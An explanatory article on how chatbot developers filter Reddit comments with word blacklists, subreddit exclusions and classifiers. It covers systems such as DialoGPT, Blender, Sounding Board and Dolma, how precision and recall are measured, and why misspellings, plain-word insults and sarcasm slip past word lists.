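# Filtering Reddit data for chatbots: word blacklists, subreddit exclusions and what gets past them

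## How does Reddit text end up in a chatbot's replies?

Reddit is a discussion website, founded in 2005, where people post links, questions and stories for others to comment on. Chatbot developers have used those comments for about a decade. Some train a language model on them so that it learns to answer as Reddit users do. Others store the comments and look one up when a user types something. Plenty of what people write on Reddit is abusive, obscene or dangerous to act on, so developers usually screen it first. The two oldest and easiest screens are a list of forbidden words and a list of forbidden forums.

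### Subreddits, votes and labels

Reddit is divided into forums called subreddits, each with its own subject and a name that begins with "r/", such as r/science or r/gaming. Any registered user can open one, and in 2018 about 138,000 were active. A post and the comments beneath it make up a thread, which can branch because users can reply to the post or to another comment. Readers vote posts and comments up or down. An item's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and Reddit shows high-scoring items more prominently. The score measures what readers of that subreddit enjoyed, so a good insult scores well in a subreddit whose members like insults.

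Under Reddit's *Content Policy*, volunteer moderators set and enforce the rules of their own subreddit, while the company's staff, the "admins", enforce rules for the whole site. The site-wide rules forbid harassment, threats of violence and hate based on identity, among other things. They don't forbid swearing, crude jokes or bad advice, and Reddit warns readers that they may find some communities "unrelatable or even offensive". A comment can therefore follow every rule and still contain text that no company wants its assistant to repeat.

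Reddit also labels material it leaves up. "NSFW", short for "not safe for work", marks a post or a whole subreddit as graphic, sexually explicit or otherwise likely to offend. A harsher measure is quarantine, which admins apply to entire subreddits. According to the 2018 rules quoted in Boing Boing's *Reddit 'quarantines' white supremacist, incel, holocaust denier, and other gross subreddits* (2018), a quarantined subreddit displays a warning that visitors must accept before they can read it, and it earns Reddit no revenue. Members can still post. *Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020) used more than 85 million posts to study two quarantined subreddits, r/TheRedPill and r/The_Donald, and found that quarantine made it harder for them to recruit newcomers. A ban closes a subreddit altogether. Reddit banned r/The_Donald in 2020, a year after quarantining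 it.

### Why chatbot builders wanted the comments

A system that learns conversation from data needs examples of messages paired with sensible replies, which used to be scarce. *A Repository of Conversational Datasets* (Henderson, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the collections researchers had. A then-recent collection of dialogues about practical tasks contained 115,424 turns, and a popular collection of technical chat about the Ubuntu operating system contained about 4 million.

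Reddit threads already contain such examples, because any comment that answers another is a reply and the chain of comments above it is the context. Henderson and colleagues, who worked at the London company PolyAI, used a public copy of Reddit's comments from January 2015 to December 2018, which contained 3,680,746,776 comments in 256,095,216 threads. Their scripts group the comments by thread and save each reply with the comment it answers, adding earlier comments in the chain as extra context. The scripts discard a pair if either half is longer than 128 characters or shorter than 9, or consists only of the placeholder "[deleted]" or "[removed]". This left 727,013,715 pairs, about one for every five comments.

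Those conditions concern length and missing text. Henderson and colleagues describe no test for offensive language, but they published the scripts rather than the processed data, partly so that others could change the filtering.

Most of the rest of Reddit was as easy to get. Pushshift, an archiving project, had been collecting the site's posts and comments since 2015 and offered them as monthly files, or "dumps", that anyone could download. In *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset*, Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) reported a total of 651,778,198 posts and 5,601,331,385 comments from June 2005 to April 2019, spread over 2,888,885 subreddits, which is too many for anyone to read through when deciding which to leave out.

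The layout of the files made some filters much easier to build than others. Each comment comes with its text, its score, the name of its subreddit and an identifier for the comment or post it replies to. A developer can exclude a subreddit by name with one line of code. The NSFW and quarantine labels are harder to use because Baumgartner and colleagues list them among the main fields for posts but not for comments. A developer who starts from the comment files has to match each comment to its post to find out whether the thread was NSFW.

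Reddit's moderation carries over only partly to archived data. If a moderator removed a comment before the archive fetched it, the file contains a placeholder instead of the text. If the moderator removed it later, the full text can remain in every copy already downloaded. Comments from banned subreddits can remain in the same way. Baumgartner and colleagues, writing a few months before Reddit banned r/The_Donald, illustrated one of their tools with a chart of the subreddit's daily comments over four years.

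### One thread, three routes

In an invented example, someone comments under a weekly post about injuries in a subreddit for runners, "My knee aches after every long run. Should I rest?" One person answers, "Only an idiot rests." Another answers, "Double the ibuprofen and keep running, it worked for me." Someone replies to the second answer, "Please don't, see a doctor." The PolyAI scripts would make three pairs from this thread. The question is the context for each of the two answers, and the ibuprofen advice is the context for the reply about seeing a doctor.

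"Only an idiot rests" is offensive content, which covers profanity, insults, slurs, hate, threats and sexual remarks. Automatic tools often give such text a numerical "toxicity" score. The ibuprofen comment is friendly and would probably score low, but it is sensitive content, which covers topics that are risky for a chatbot to handle even when the wording is polite, such as medical advice, drugs, suicide, politics or religion. A list of forbidden words can easily include "idiot", but to block the ibuprofen comment it would have to include "ibuprofen", which would also remove every sensible remark about the drug.

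How the comments reach a user depends on the type of system. In a generative system, such as Microsoft's DialoGPT or Facebook's Blender, the pairs of context and reply become training examples. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make each reply more probable after its context. When a user later mentions a sore knee, the model composes a sentence that no Reddit user wrote, which may be scornful or may recommend painkillers. Deleting one bad comment from the training data does little if thousands of similar ones remain.

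A retrieval system repeats a stored comment unchanged. Sounding Board, a 2017 socialbot (a chatbot built for casual conversation), got some of its material from Reddit this way. In the matching method that Henderson and colleagues tested, one neural network turns the user's message into a list of numbers, a second does the same for each candidate reply, and the system picks the reply whose numbers fit best. They tested it by hiding the true Reddit reply among 99 random ones. Their network picked the true one 61.3% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the better of two keyword methods and 1% for guessing. The test measures only fit, so if the true reply was an insult, choosing it counts as a success. A reply that fits well can also be wrong for the user because it was written for someone else. "Keep running, it worked for me" is bad advice for a sore knee and could be far worse for a user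 who has just mentioned chest pain.

An answer engine, such as Reddit's own Reddit Answers, searches for posts when the user asks a question and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Here the user might read, "Some runners recommend increasing their ibuprofen and continuing to train." This answer leaves out the insult but keeps the advice, which now sounds more authoritative than it did in the thread.

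A developer can step in at three points:

- **The source.** Subreddit exclusion leaves out every comment from a listed subreddit, whatever the comment says. An allowlist reverses the policy and admits only comments from named subreddits. Few people would think to exclude a forum for runners, so the whole invented thread would probably pass the first kind of list.
- **The comment.** A word blacklist drops any comment that contains a listed word or phrase. (Some developers call it a "blocklist".) A classifier, a model trained on labelled examples, instead judges the comment as a whole. A blacklist with "idiot" on it removes the first answer and keeps the second.
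- **The output.** An output filter checks the finished reply just before the user sees it. It can use either a blacklist or a classifier, and it is the only one of these checks that can catch an offensive sentence a generative system has made up from harmless parts.

For a generative system, the first two checks, on the source and the comment, happen once, before training, and a mistake is hard to undo because the developer may have to retrain the model. A retrieval system's developer can delete a bad comment from the store the day they find it. An answer engine may pick up a post written an hour ago, so any such check has to run during the search.

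### Precision and recall

Suppose a developer takes 1,000 comments, and human readers judge 50 of them offensive. A blacklist flags 40 comments. Thirty of those are among the 50, and the other 10 are harmless, such as one offering an "idiot-proof guide to lacing your shoes".

Recall is the share of offensive comments that the filter catches, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are offensive, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. The filter also deleted 10 harmless comments. Deleting harmless or valuable text is called over-removal.

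Adding words to the list tends to raise recall but lower precision, because each new word also has innocent uses. Accuracy alone doesn't show this trade-off. The blacklist in the example judged 970 of the 1,000 comments correctly, but a filter that flagged nothing would have got 950 right.

Small gaps in recall also matter more at Reddit's scale. At a hypothetical rate of 2%, about 14.5 million of the 727 million pairs would have an offensive reply. A filter with 90% recall would leave nearly 1.5 million of those in the training data.

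### Who can get the text in 2026

Open access to Reddit's data is ending. In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for its API, the channel through which programs fetch posts in bulk, and said that Pushshift had broken the API's rules. The old data dumps remained available, however. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), a comparison of Reddit with another platform, used monthly Reddit files from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing service for research data.

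New text is getting harder to collect. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* that Reddit would end its RSS feeds, which let people follow new posts from outside the site, and close public API access in March 2027. Reddit said it was ending the feeds because of large-scale scraping, the automated copying of pages. It also planned to start testing a login-only version of the site in the last quarter of 2026, according to Vargas (2026) in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said this change would improve the experience for users, strengthen the advertising business and protect against bots. The blogger Nick Heer found only two of these reasons believable, and argued in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (2026) that the company was not making enough money for its shareholders.

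The September announcement that Constantin covered also affects moderation, the first filter that Reddit text passes through. New subreddits will no longer be able to use Automod, an automatic moderation tool, to remove or approve posts. Reddit had already replaced parts of Automod with AI enforcement of rules in August. Developers who collect Reddit text from now on will get comments that have passed through a different kind of filter.

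Companies that pay for Reddit's data are in a better position. Google has a licence widely reported at $60 million, and OpenAI has one that runs until 2027. MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reported in October that such deals would survive the closure of the API, but their longer future is less certain. In July, International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) cited reports that Reddit would not extend Google's right to train on its content. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reported that Reddit then announced no new licences with its second-quarter results, and that its shares fell 21% even though sales had risen 61% to $805 million.

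Reddit is also suing companies that it accuses of taking the text without a licence. It alleges that Perplexity, which runs an answer engine, and SerpApi, which sells data scraped from search results, obtained its posts from Google's results pages. In the summer of 2026, a federal judge let most of that case go ahead (MediaPost, *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi*, 2026). Masnick had objected that the copyright in the posts belongs to the users who wrote them, and that SerpApi was scraping Google, not Reddit (*Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, 2026). In a separate case against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a judge found the company bound by Reddit's user agreement, and Anthropic failed to keep Reddit's five claims in federal court (Rijo, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*,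 2026). Antitrust counterclaims against Reddit allege that Bing, DuckDuckGo and two other search engines lost access to the site in July 2024 (Rijo, *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*, 2026).

These disputes are about price and permission, and outsiders learn very little from them about what a developer does with the comments after getting them. Around 2020, builders of research chatbots often published descriptions of their filters, sometimes including the subreddits they left out. Companies that make today's commercial models seldom publish that much detail, so most of what outsiders can check about word blacklists and subreddit exclusions comes from the older systems.

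## How do the word and subreddit filters work?

Both filters use a list. The subreddit filter is simpler because the program only has to compare names. Before the program can search a comment's text, the developer has to decide what counts as a match.

### Matching words

A program that matches substrings looks for each listed word anywhere in the comment, even inside other words. With "ass" on the list, it flags "class" and "passed". A program that matches whole words first splits the comment at spaces and punctuation, then compares each word with the list. It doesn't flag "class", but it also misses "dumbass" unless that word is on the list too.

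Filters usually convert all text to lower case before comparing words, because "IDIOT" and "idiot" are different strings to a computer. The conversion occasionally removes useful information, such as the capital letter that distinguishes the name Dick from the insult.

A whole-word filter that lists only "idiot" also misses "idiots". The developer can list every form, strip common endings before looking a word up, or write a regular expression, which is a pattern that can match many strings. The pattern `\bidiot(s|ic)?\b` matches "idiot", "idiots" and "idiotic" as whole words. A pattern that is too broad, such as "ass" followed by any letters, also matches "assist" and "assessment".

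A blacklist entry can be a phrase instead of a single word. Blocking "kill" would remove many harmless comments about steep hills, video games and houseplants. The phrase "kill yourself" removes far fewer comments, but the filter only catches those exact words side by side, so it misses "kill urself".

This pseudocode matches whole words and phrases and ignores capitals:

```
blacklist = {"idiot", "ass", "kill yourself"}
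longest   = 2                    # words in the longest entry

function is_flagged(comment):
    words = split(lowercase(comment))      # drops punctuation
    for each position p in words:
        for n from 1 to longest:
            if the n words starting at p are in blacklist:
                return true
    return false

function keep(comment):
    return comment.subreddit is not in excluded_subreddits
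           and not is_flagged(comment.text)
```

Looking a string up in a set like this takes about as long with 3,000 entries as with three, so a blacklist is cheap enough to run on billions of comments. Here is what it does with five invented comments, next to a version that matches substrings:

| Comment | Offensive? | Whole words | Substrings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only an IDIOT rests." | Yes | Drop | Drop |
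| "Idiots like you ruin every race." | Yes | Keep | Drop |
| "I passed my first-aid class." | No | Keep | Drop |
| "That hill will kill your calves." | No | Keep | Keep |
| "Nobody would miss you." | Yes | Keep | Keep |

Whole-word matching catches one of the three offensive comments and raises no false alarms, so its recall is 33% and its precision is 100%. Substring matching catches two but also drops the comment about the first-aid class, so its recall and precision are both 67%. Adding "idiots" to the list would give the whole-word filter the same recall without the false alarm. Both filters would still miss the third offensive comment, because it contains no word that anyone would want to list.

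When the program finds a match, it can discard the comment as a reply but keep it as context for the comments below it. It can also discard the comment and everything beneath it, or replace the bad word with a harmless one and keep the rest. Published systems have used all three methods, so two developers with identical lists could end up with quite different data.

### Where the lists come from

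Developers often start from a free list. Staff at the stock-photo company Shutterstock posted a well-known one on GitHub, the *List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, which has about 400 English entries. Shutterstock used it to keep such words out of its search suggestions. Google researchers later used it to build C4, a large collection of web text, and removed any page that contained even one listed word. Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, posted a longer list of more than 1,300 English terms and warned that many people wouldn't find some of them offensive.

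A word list designed mainly to keep obscenity out of a photo library's search suggestions may not suit a chatbot, which also has to avoid insulting its user.

Other developers write their own word blacklists. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) reports that Amazon's staff compiled a list of about 800 offensive words by hand for the Alexa Prize, the company's competition for socialbots built by university teams. Lists of subreddits can come from people's judgement, Reddit's NSFW labels or a word blacklist. Amazon's staff used a blacklist, sorting subreddits by how many of the listed words they contained.

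### DialoGPT's filters

DialoGPT is the generative system that Microsoft released in November 2019, and its developers used a word blacklist and subreddit exclusion together. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DIALOGPT*, started from Reddit comment chains posted between 2005 and 2017. They followed each chain from its first comment to its last and treated the whole path as one training example. They then removed an example if any of these conditions held:

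1. The context or the reply contained a web address.
2. The reply contained a repetition of at least three words.
3. The reply contained none of the 50 most frequent English words, such as "the" or "of", which suggested that it wasn't in English.
4. The reply contained a square bracket or similar marker, which might be formatting code.
5. The context and the reply together ran to more than 200 words.
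6. The reply contained a phrase from a large blacklist of offensive language.

They also left out "a large number of subreddits" identified as likely to contain offensive content. Finally, they removed examples with bland replies, defined as those in which 90% of the three-word sequences appeared more than 1,000 times in the data. These made up about 1% of the total. The filters left 147,116,725 examples containing 1.8 billion words.

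Only the sixth condition and the subreddit exclusion are meant to remove offensive content, but the other conditions sometimes remove it by accident. "Pathetic loser" contains none of the 50 most common words, so the third condition would remove it as probable non-English. "You are a pathetic loser" passes that test and reaches the model unless the blacklist catches it.

Zhang and colleagues give too little detail to judge how good the blacklist was. They don't list the words or the subreddits, or explain who chose them. "Phrase matching" implies that entries could be longer than one word, but a reader can't tell whether "idiot" was on the list or whether the program would have caught "idiots". They also don't report how many examples each condition removed, apart from the bland ones, so a reader can't tell from the total of 147 million whether the blacklist removed 1% of the candidates or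 20%.

### Was the context checked?

Zhang and colleagues write that the blacklist applied to the reply, but they don't mention the context. They name both when a condition covers both, as with web addresses and length, which suggests that the omission isn't just loose wording.

It's easy to assume that an unchecked context does no harm, because the model learns to produce the reply and only reads the context. DialoGPT's training makes the matter more complicated. Zhang and colleagues treat a chain of comments $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_K$ as one long text, and train the model to make every comment after the first more probable given the ones before it:

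$$p(T_K,\dots,T_2 \mid T_1)=\prod_{i=2}^{K} p(T_i \mid T_1,\dots,T_{i-1})$$

In a chain of three comments, the middle one is both the reply to the first and part of the context for the third. If a filter checked only the last comment in each chain, the model would still be trained to produce any insults in the middle.

The released code gives every comment in the training data a weight of 0 or 1, which could prevent this. A weight of 0 would let the model read a comment as context without learning to produce it. The code is a Microsoft package that downloads the raw Reddit files and rebuilds the training data. The rebuilt file should have 146,846,215 lines, only 270,510 fewer than the number of examples in the paper, so the package must contain the filters or something equivalent to them.

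Microsoft's instructions don't explain why a comment gets a 0. In *Tokens in multi-turn setting*, a public GitHub discussion of the code, one user wrote that the zeros mark sentences to filter out, and that DialoGPT's developers used them to avoid training on offensive language. Another thought that only the first comment in each chain should get a 0, because it isn't a reply. They didn't settle the question, and neither gave evidence from the script that assigns the weights.

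The first reading fits the paper well. If it is right, an offensive comment in the middle of a chain gets a 0 but stays in the file as context for whatever people wrote next. The model is then trained to produce the replies, but not the comment itself. Some of the replies would be useful, such as "Please don't talk to people like that." Others, such as "Couldn't have put it better myself", would contain no bad words but be terrible replies to a racist joke. Microsoft warned on the project page for *DialoGPT* (2019) that the model may tend to agree with offensive statements. It didn't attribute this to unchecked contexts, and agreeable replies are common enough on Reddit to cause it anyway.

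Microsoft counts 3.87 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the contexts of the rebuilt file and 2.14 billion in the replies. If the blacklist was never applied to the contexts, about 64% of the tokens went unchecked where the model read them.

A filter can easily check both a reply and its context. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) describes a rule that removes a reply from the training data if either one triggers a safety classifier. The same rule would work with a word list. It removes replies that agree with a racist joke, but also polite objections to it, so a model trained this way gets less practice at responding to abuse. A second rule in the paper removes all of an author's posts if more than 12% of them trigger the classifier. This can catch a subtly nasty comment if its author is usually more obvious.

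### Deleting everything below a bad comment

Google filtered the training data for its chatbot Meena with a classifier, whereas DialoGPT's filter used a blacklist. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes the data as "public domain social media conversations" but doesn't name Reddit as the source, so Meena is evidence about filtering methods but perhaps not about Reddit. The conversations branched like Reddit threads, with each message attached to the one it answers.

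Adiwardana and colleagues removed a message if a commercial text classifier judged it potentially unsafe or offensive. They don't identify the classifier or give the score at which it rejected a message, and they mention no word blacklist. Their six other rules dealt with quality:

- fewer than 2 or more than 128 subwords (pieces of words);
- less than 70% alphabetic characters;
- a web address;
- an author with "bot" in their username;
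- text repeated more than 100 times;
- heavy overlap with the message it answered.

The username rule is a small case of substring matching, and it would silence anyone called "botanist42" along with the real bots.

When a message failed any of these tests, Adiwardana and colleagues also dropped every message beneath it, which they describe as a simplification. A message therefore survives only if every message above it does, so the classifier has passed every context as well as every reply. DialoGPT's published rules don't guarantee this. However, one false alarm near the top of a thread can remove hundreds of harmless messages below it. Google apparently still had enough data, with 867 million pairs of context and reply remaining, amounting to 40 billion words.

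Facebook's Blender deleted branches in the same way but hardly ever because of anything offensive. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, started with Reddit comments up to July 2019. They removed a comment and all the comments below it in any of nine cases:

- The author was a known bot.
- The comment came from a known non-English subreddit.
- Reddit's data marked it as removed or deleted.
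- It was longer than 2,048 characters and contained no spaces.
- It was longer than 128 tokens.
- It was shorter than 5 characters.
- It contained a web address.
- It began with a character outside the basic English set, such as an emoji or an accented letter.
- It was more than seven levels deep in the thread.

One of the nine rules excludes subreddits, but it does so by language. The only rule that bears on offensiveness filters out removed comments, so it depends partly on what Reddit's moderators have taken down. The sentence "Only an idiot rests" would pass all nine rules.

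About 1.5 billion comments remained, with 56.8 billion tokens in the replies and 88.8 billion in the contexts. Roller and colleagues later checked human replies from the Reddit data they had set aside for testing against a list of unsafe words, which flagged 12.9% of them. At that rate, roughly 190 million of the 1.5 billion comments would contain a listed word. Many of those words would be ordinary swearing, which a developer might still want to remove.

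The 2019 PolyAI scripts by Henderson and colleagues likewise filtered only by length and missing text. Roller and colleagues dealt with offensive language later, by giving Blender a second, smaller round of training on conversations between paid participants who were told not to use toxic language. The same word list flagged only 0.32% of human replies in one of those collections of conversations. Roller and colleagues also suggested running a classifier on the chatbot's finished replies.

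*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* argues for cleaning the large first collection of data rather than relying on the second round of training, because a model trained on offensive language in the first collection can remember it and use it later.

### Starting from ten subreddits

Sounding Board, the University of Washington socialbot that won the first Alexa Prize in 2017, was a retrieval system, so it didn't need 100 million examples. Its content had to be short, interesting and suitable for playing aloud in a home where children might be listening.

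*Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (Fang, 2019) names ten subreddits as sources for its socialbot. Fun facts came from r/TodayILearned, amusing thoughts from r/ShowerThoughts and practical advice from r/LifeProTips. Headlines came from seven more, covering news, world news, politics, technology, science, futurology and sports. This is an allowlist, though a developer could also describe it as choosing good material. The team first tried r/ChangeMyView, where people invite others to argue with their opinions, but dropped it because the posts were too serious, controversial and political for casual conversation.

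Most of this material was post titles rather than comments. In the three subreddits for facts, thoughts and tips, community rules made nearly every title informative and complete on its own, so Sounding Board could read one out without the rest of the thread. Because titles aren't replies to other users, Sounding Board also avoided much of what makes comments risky.

The remaining posts then had to pass several more checks:

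- **Votes.** Each subreddit had its own minimum score, which the team used to remove posts that were likely to be dull or controversial.
- **Words.** The team merged profanity lists from several sources and added sensitive or unpleasant words such as "kill" and "suicide".
- **Phrases.** They also blocked wording that was harmless in itself but common in offensive remarks, such as "your mother".
- **Form.** They removed or simplified long posts and posts with web addresses, and dropped those with characters that don't work in speech, such as hashtags.

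The blacklist includes "kill" and "suicide", which aren't swear words and can appear in serious news posts. Listing them turns a filter for offensive content into a crude filter for sensitive content, which also removes most headlines about murder. That is probably worthwhile for a cheerful chatbot, but it would be a strange choice for a system meant to discuss the news.

Blacklisting a phrase helps when blocking a single word would remove too much harmless text. "Mother" is too broad to list, but "your mother" appears in enough insults that the team chose to block it, even though this also removes text such as "call your mother on her birthday".

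After these steps, about 30,000 fun facts, 24,000 thoughts and 1,000 tips remained. A determined person could read them all in a few weeks, while DialoGPT's data is too large for anyone to read. The headlines changed every day, so the automatic checks had to screen new ones.

Sounding Board also had an output filter, called an "utterance purifier" (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, *Sounding Board*, 2018). It was there partly because the bot sometimes repeated the user's own words, which filtering the Reddit data could not clean up. The filter replaced each profanity with a random noun from a list of innocuous ones, rather than blocking the reply. Test users found some of the results funny. The method works much better on rude words than on rude ideas, because an insult is often still recognisable after a harmless noun replaces the profanity.

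Allowlists can be larger. For DSTC 8, a research contest in building dialogue systems, the instructions for *Code to generate the Reddit corpus for the DSTC 8 competition* describe a collection drawn from 1,000 "relatively non-toxic" subreddits, each with over 75,000 subscribers. The subscriber requirement leaves out the great majority of subreddits, including small forums, which are harder for an outsider to judge.

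### Grading the words

A blacklist normally treats every entry alike, but the developers of Eve, a socialbot in the 2018 Alexa Prize, divided their list of offensive words into three grades, according to Khatri and colleagues. The first held blatantly offensive words. The second held words that often occur around offensive language but aren't necessarily offensive themselves. The third held words that might offend a particular user, which Eve would discuss only with that user's permission.

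The grading makes sense because the words pose different problems. A slur has almost no acceptable use in a chatbot's reply. A word that often appears near slurs is only weak evidence, so a filter might reasonably require a second sign before acting on it. Whether a word that offends only some people is acceptable is for the user to decide. This works only while the system is running, because a developer preparing training data has no user to ask.

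Other teams in the same competition used simpler checks. Slugbot, Iris and Fantom ran a profanity checker over each reply before sending it. Tartan's developers trained a classifier on Reddit comments, using Reddit's own "controversial" score as the signal for what to avoid. That score is free and covers millions of comments, but it measures disagreement among voters, so an insult that is popular in a like-minded subreddit may not count as controversial.

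### Dolma's 26,123 subreddits

Published filters have become more detailed since then. Dolma is the non-profit Allen Institute for AI's open collection of text for training language models. Its Reddit portion comes from Pushshift and runs from December 2005 to March 2023. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe how they filtered this portion.

They excluded 26,123 subreddits, which they describe as banned or NSFW. To find the banned ones, they merged several existing lists, mostly from posts on Reddit. They counted a subreddit as NSFW if more than 10% of its posts carried the NSFW label. Developers can repeat this calculation to catch new subreddits they haven't heard of, but it only works if people label their posts. A subreddit full of harassment but without nudity or gore could stay under 10% for years, and would then be excluded only if it was on one of the lists of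 banned subreddits.

Soldaini and colleagues also removed posts that their authors had marked as "over 18", text that authors or moderators had deleted, comments with fewer than three votes, and comments shorter than 500 characters. They used classifiers, not a word blacklist, to find toxic text in what remained.

The length rule probably removes more insults than it appears to. "Only an idiot rests" has about 20 characters, so the rule would remove it before any classifier saw it, along with nearly every other one-line insult on Reddit. But the rule would not catch a long, carefully argued racist post.

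The question about context mostly doesn't arise in Dolma, because Soldaini and colleagues stored each post or comment as a separate document, without the thread around it. They chose this format because models trained on it did better in their tests. Each comment therefore has to pass the filters by itself. The model also sees much less of how Reddit users reply to one another, and those replies were the reason for training DialoGPT and Blender on Reddit comments.

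The institute published its list of excluded subreddits, so anyone can check whether a particular forum is on it. The main training mixture for OLMo 2, the family of models the institute released in late 2024, had no separate Reddit portion.

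## What do these filters miss?

Developers of Reddit-trained chatbots have described their word blacklists much more often than they have tested how well they work. The most detailed test comes from Amazon, which evaluated the list of about 800 offensive words its staff compiled for the Alexa Prize.

### Amazon's test of 800 words

Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Offensive Content in Open-domain Conversations using Two Stage Semi-supervision*, ran the list on 5,929 utterances from spoken conversations with socialbots. Human annotators had marked 1,517 of them as sensitive. Some were plain insults, such as "you're stupid", and others were racist, violent or sexual. The annotators also included requests such as "tell me something dirty", so "sensitive" here covers offensive content and some material that is merely risky for a chatbot to handle.

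The blacklist caught about 373 of the 1,517 sensitive utterances and missed about 1,144, a recall of 24.6%. It also flagged two or three of the 4,412 harmless ones, so its precision was 99.4%.

Nearly everything this filter removed should have been removed, so a developer who checked only the removed text would have thought the filter almost perfect. The misses show up only if someone reads the text that passed. They are also hard to see from the accuracy figure. In their report on the 2018 Alexa Prize, Khatri and colleagues give the blacklist an accuracy of 80.6%, but a filter that flagged nothing would have scored 74.4%.

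The recall figure shouldn't be applied directly to Reddit. The test utterances had a median length of four words, compared with 11 for the Reddit comments in the same study. Longer comments have more chances to include a listed word, which would raise recall on Reddit. But people also disguise swear words when they type online, which would lower recall. The test probably contained few of these disguised words because its utterances were spoken.

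Some of the labels are also debatable. The examples of sensitive content include "Santa claus is the most elaborate lie ever told", which is reasonable to block on a smart speaker in a family home but isn't offensive in the ordinary sense. No word list could be expected to catch it. Recall would probably have been higher with a narrower definition of sensitive content. The study is good evidence that a carefully made list can miss most of what its owner wants to block, but we can't infer from it what share DialoGPT's unpublished list missed.

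### Training on the sweariest subreddits

Khatri and colleagues wanted to train a classifier to recognise the utterances the blacklist missed, but they had no large collection of labelled conversations, so they used the blacklist and Reddit to make one.

They ranked more than 5,000 subreddits by the percentage of words that were on the blacklist. The highest was 9.7%. They took sensitive examples from the 144 subreddits above 1.0% and harmless examples from the 2,802 below 0.2%, and left out those in between.

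The first version of the training data labeled each comment by its subreddit, so a comment from one of the 144 subreddits counted as sensitive even if it contained no listed word. Many of these labels must have been wrong, since people in foul-mouthed subreddits also say "thanks" and "good point". But the method let the classifier learn from words that weren't on the list. If people in those subreddits often call one another "sicko", the classifier can learn that the word suggests a comment is sensitive.

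Khatri and colleagues selected comments more strictly for the second version. They first trained a helper classifier on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that people had labelled for toxicity. From the most sensitive subreddits, they then took 7 million comments that the helper gave a probability above 0.8 and 3 million that contained a blacklisted word. From the least sensitive subreddits, they took 10 million comments that the helper scored below 0.3 and that contained no blacklisted word. On each version they trained the same kind of neural network, which reads a sentence in both directions before classifying it.

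This is how the filters did on the 5,929 utterances. The counts are approximate and follow from the percentages.

| Filter | Precision | Recall | Sensitive, missed | Harmless, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word blacklist | 99.4% | 24.6% | 1,144 | 2 |
| Classifier trained on Wikipedia comments | 99.5% | 41.0% | 895 | 3 |
| Classifier trained on tweets | 49.2% | 65.3% | 526 | 1,023 |
| Classifier trained on Reddit, first version | 85.4% | 85.4% | 221 | 221 |
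| Classifier trained on Reddit, second version | 90.1% | 92.0% | 121 | 153 |

The study's main result for the second version is an F1 score of 95.5%, which combines precision and recall. This appears to be an average that includes the harmless utterances, which are easier to classify and three times as common as the sensitive ones. For the sensitive utterances alone, the F1 score works out at about 91%.

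That is still a large improvement on the blacklist, and it wasn't limited to speech. The second Reddit classifier also did slightly better on tweets than the classifier trained on tweets, with an F1 score of 88.7% compared with 87.1%. The improvement over the blacklist came with about 150 false alarms, compared with the blacklist's two. Newer classifiers have replaced this one, but the comparison is still useful because it tests a word list and its alternatives on the same text.

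### How comments get past a word list

Changing the spelling is the most obvious way to get past a word list. Khatri and colleagues mention "F!ck" and a version with extra letters on the end. Milder examples are "id10t", "stuuupid" and "i d i o t", none of which matches "idiot" or "stupid".

A developer can undo some of these disguises before matching, for instance by changing 1 to "i" and 0 to "o". Stretched words are harder to handle. If the program shortens every run of repeated letters to one, "stuuupid" becomes "stupid", but "ass" becomes "as", and the filter starts deleting comments that contain one of the most common words in English. If it instead shortens runs of three or more letters to two, "assss" becomes "ass", but "stuuupid" becomes "stuupid" and gets through. A developer can try several versions of each word, so this is probably the most fixable of the list's problems.

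Insults made of ordinary words are much harder for a blacklist to catch. The blacklist missed "They are fat and ugly", which all four classifiers caught. Both adjectives have innocent uses, such as describing an envelope or a carpet, and the sentence is an insult only because it describes people. The blacklist also missed "why don't you get a life you sicko". Adding "sicko" to the list would have caught this comment, but the compilers would have had to anticipate the word.

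The organisers of the first Alexa Prize found the same difference between swearing and insults when they tested simple classifiers that looked at words and short sequences of words (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, *Conversational AI*, 2018). Their best recall was 90% for profanity, 70% for racially offensive replies and only 40% for insults. A program that looks for words can find most profanity because it uses a limited set of them, but people can make an insult out of almost anything.

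Insults are also the most common kind of abuse on Reddit, by one count. Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, read a random sample of 500 comments that an automatic tool had scored as severely toxic. They classed 63.4% as insults, 14.2% as attacks on someone's identity, 12.0% as demands that someone leave the conversation and 5.5% as threats. The tool is more likely to flag blunt language, so the sample probably underrepresents the quiet insults that a word list would miss.

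Sarcasm also got past the classifiers. The blacklist and all four classifiers that Khatri and colleagues compared on individual examples missed this one: "You've done so well for someone with your education level." Khatri and colleagues attribute the failure to sarcasm, though the remark may be better described as condescending. It would be a compliment if it stopped after "well", but the rest reveals the speaker's low expectations, which no single word expresses.

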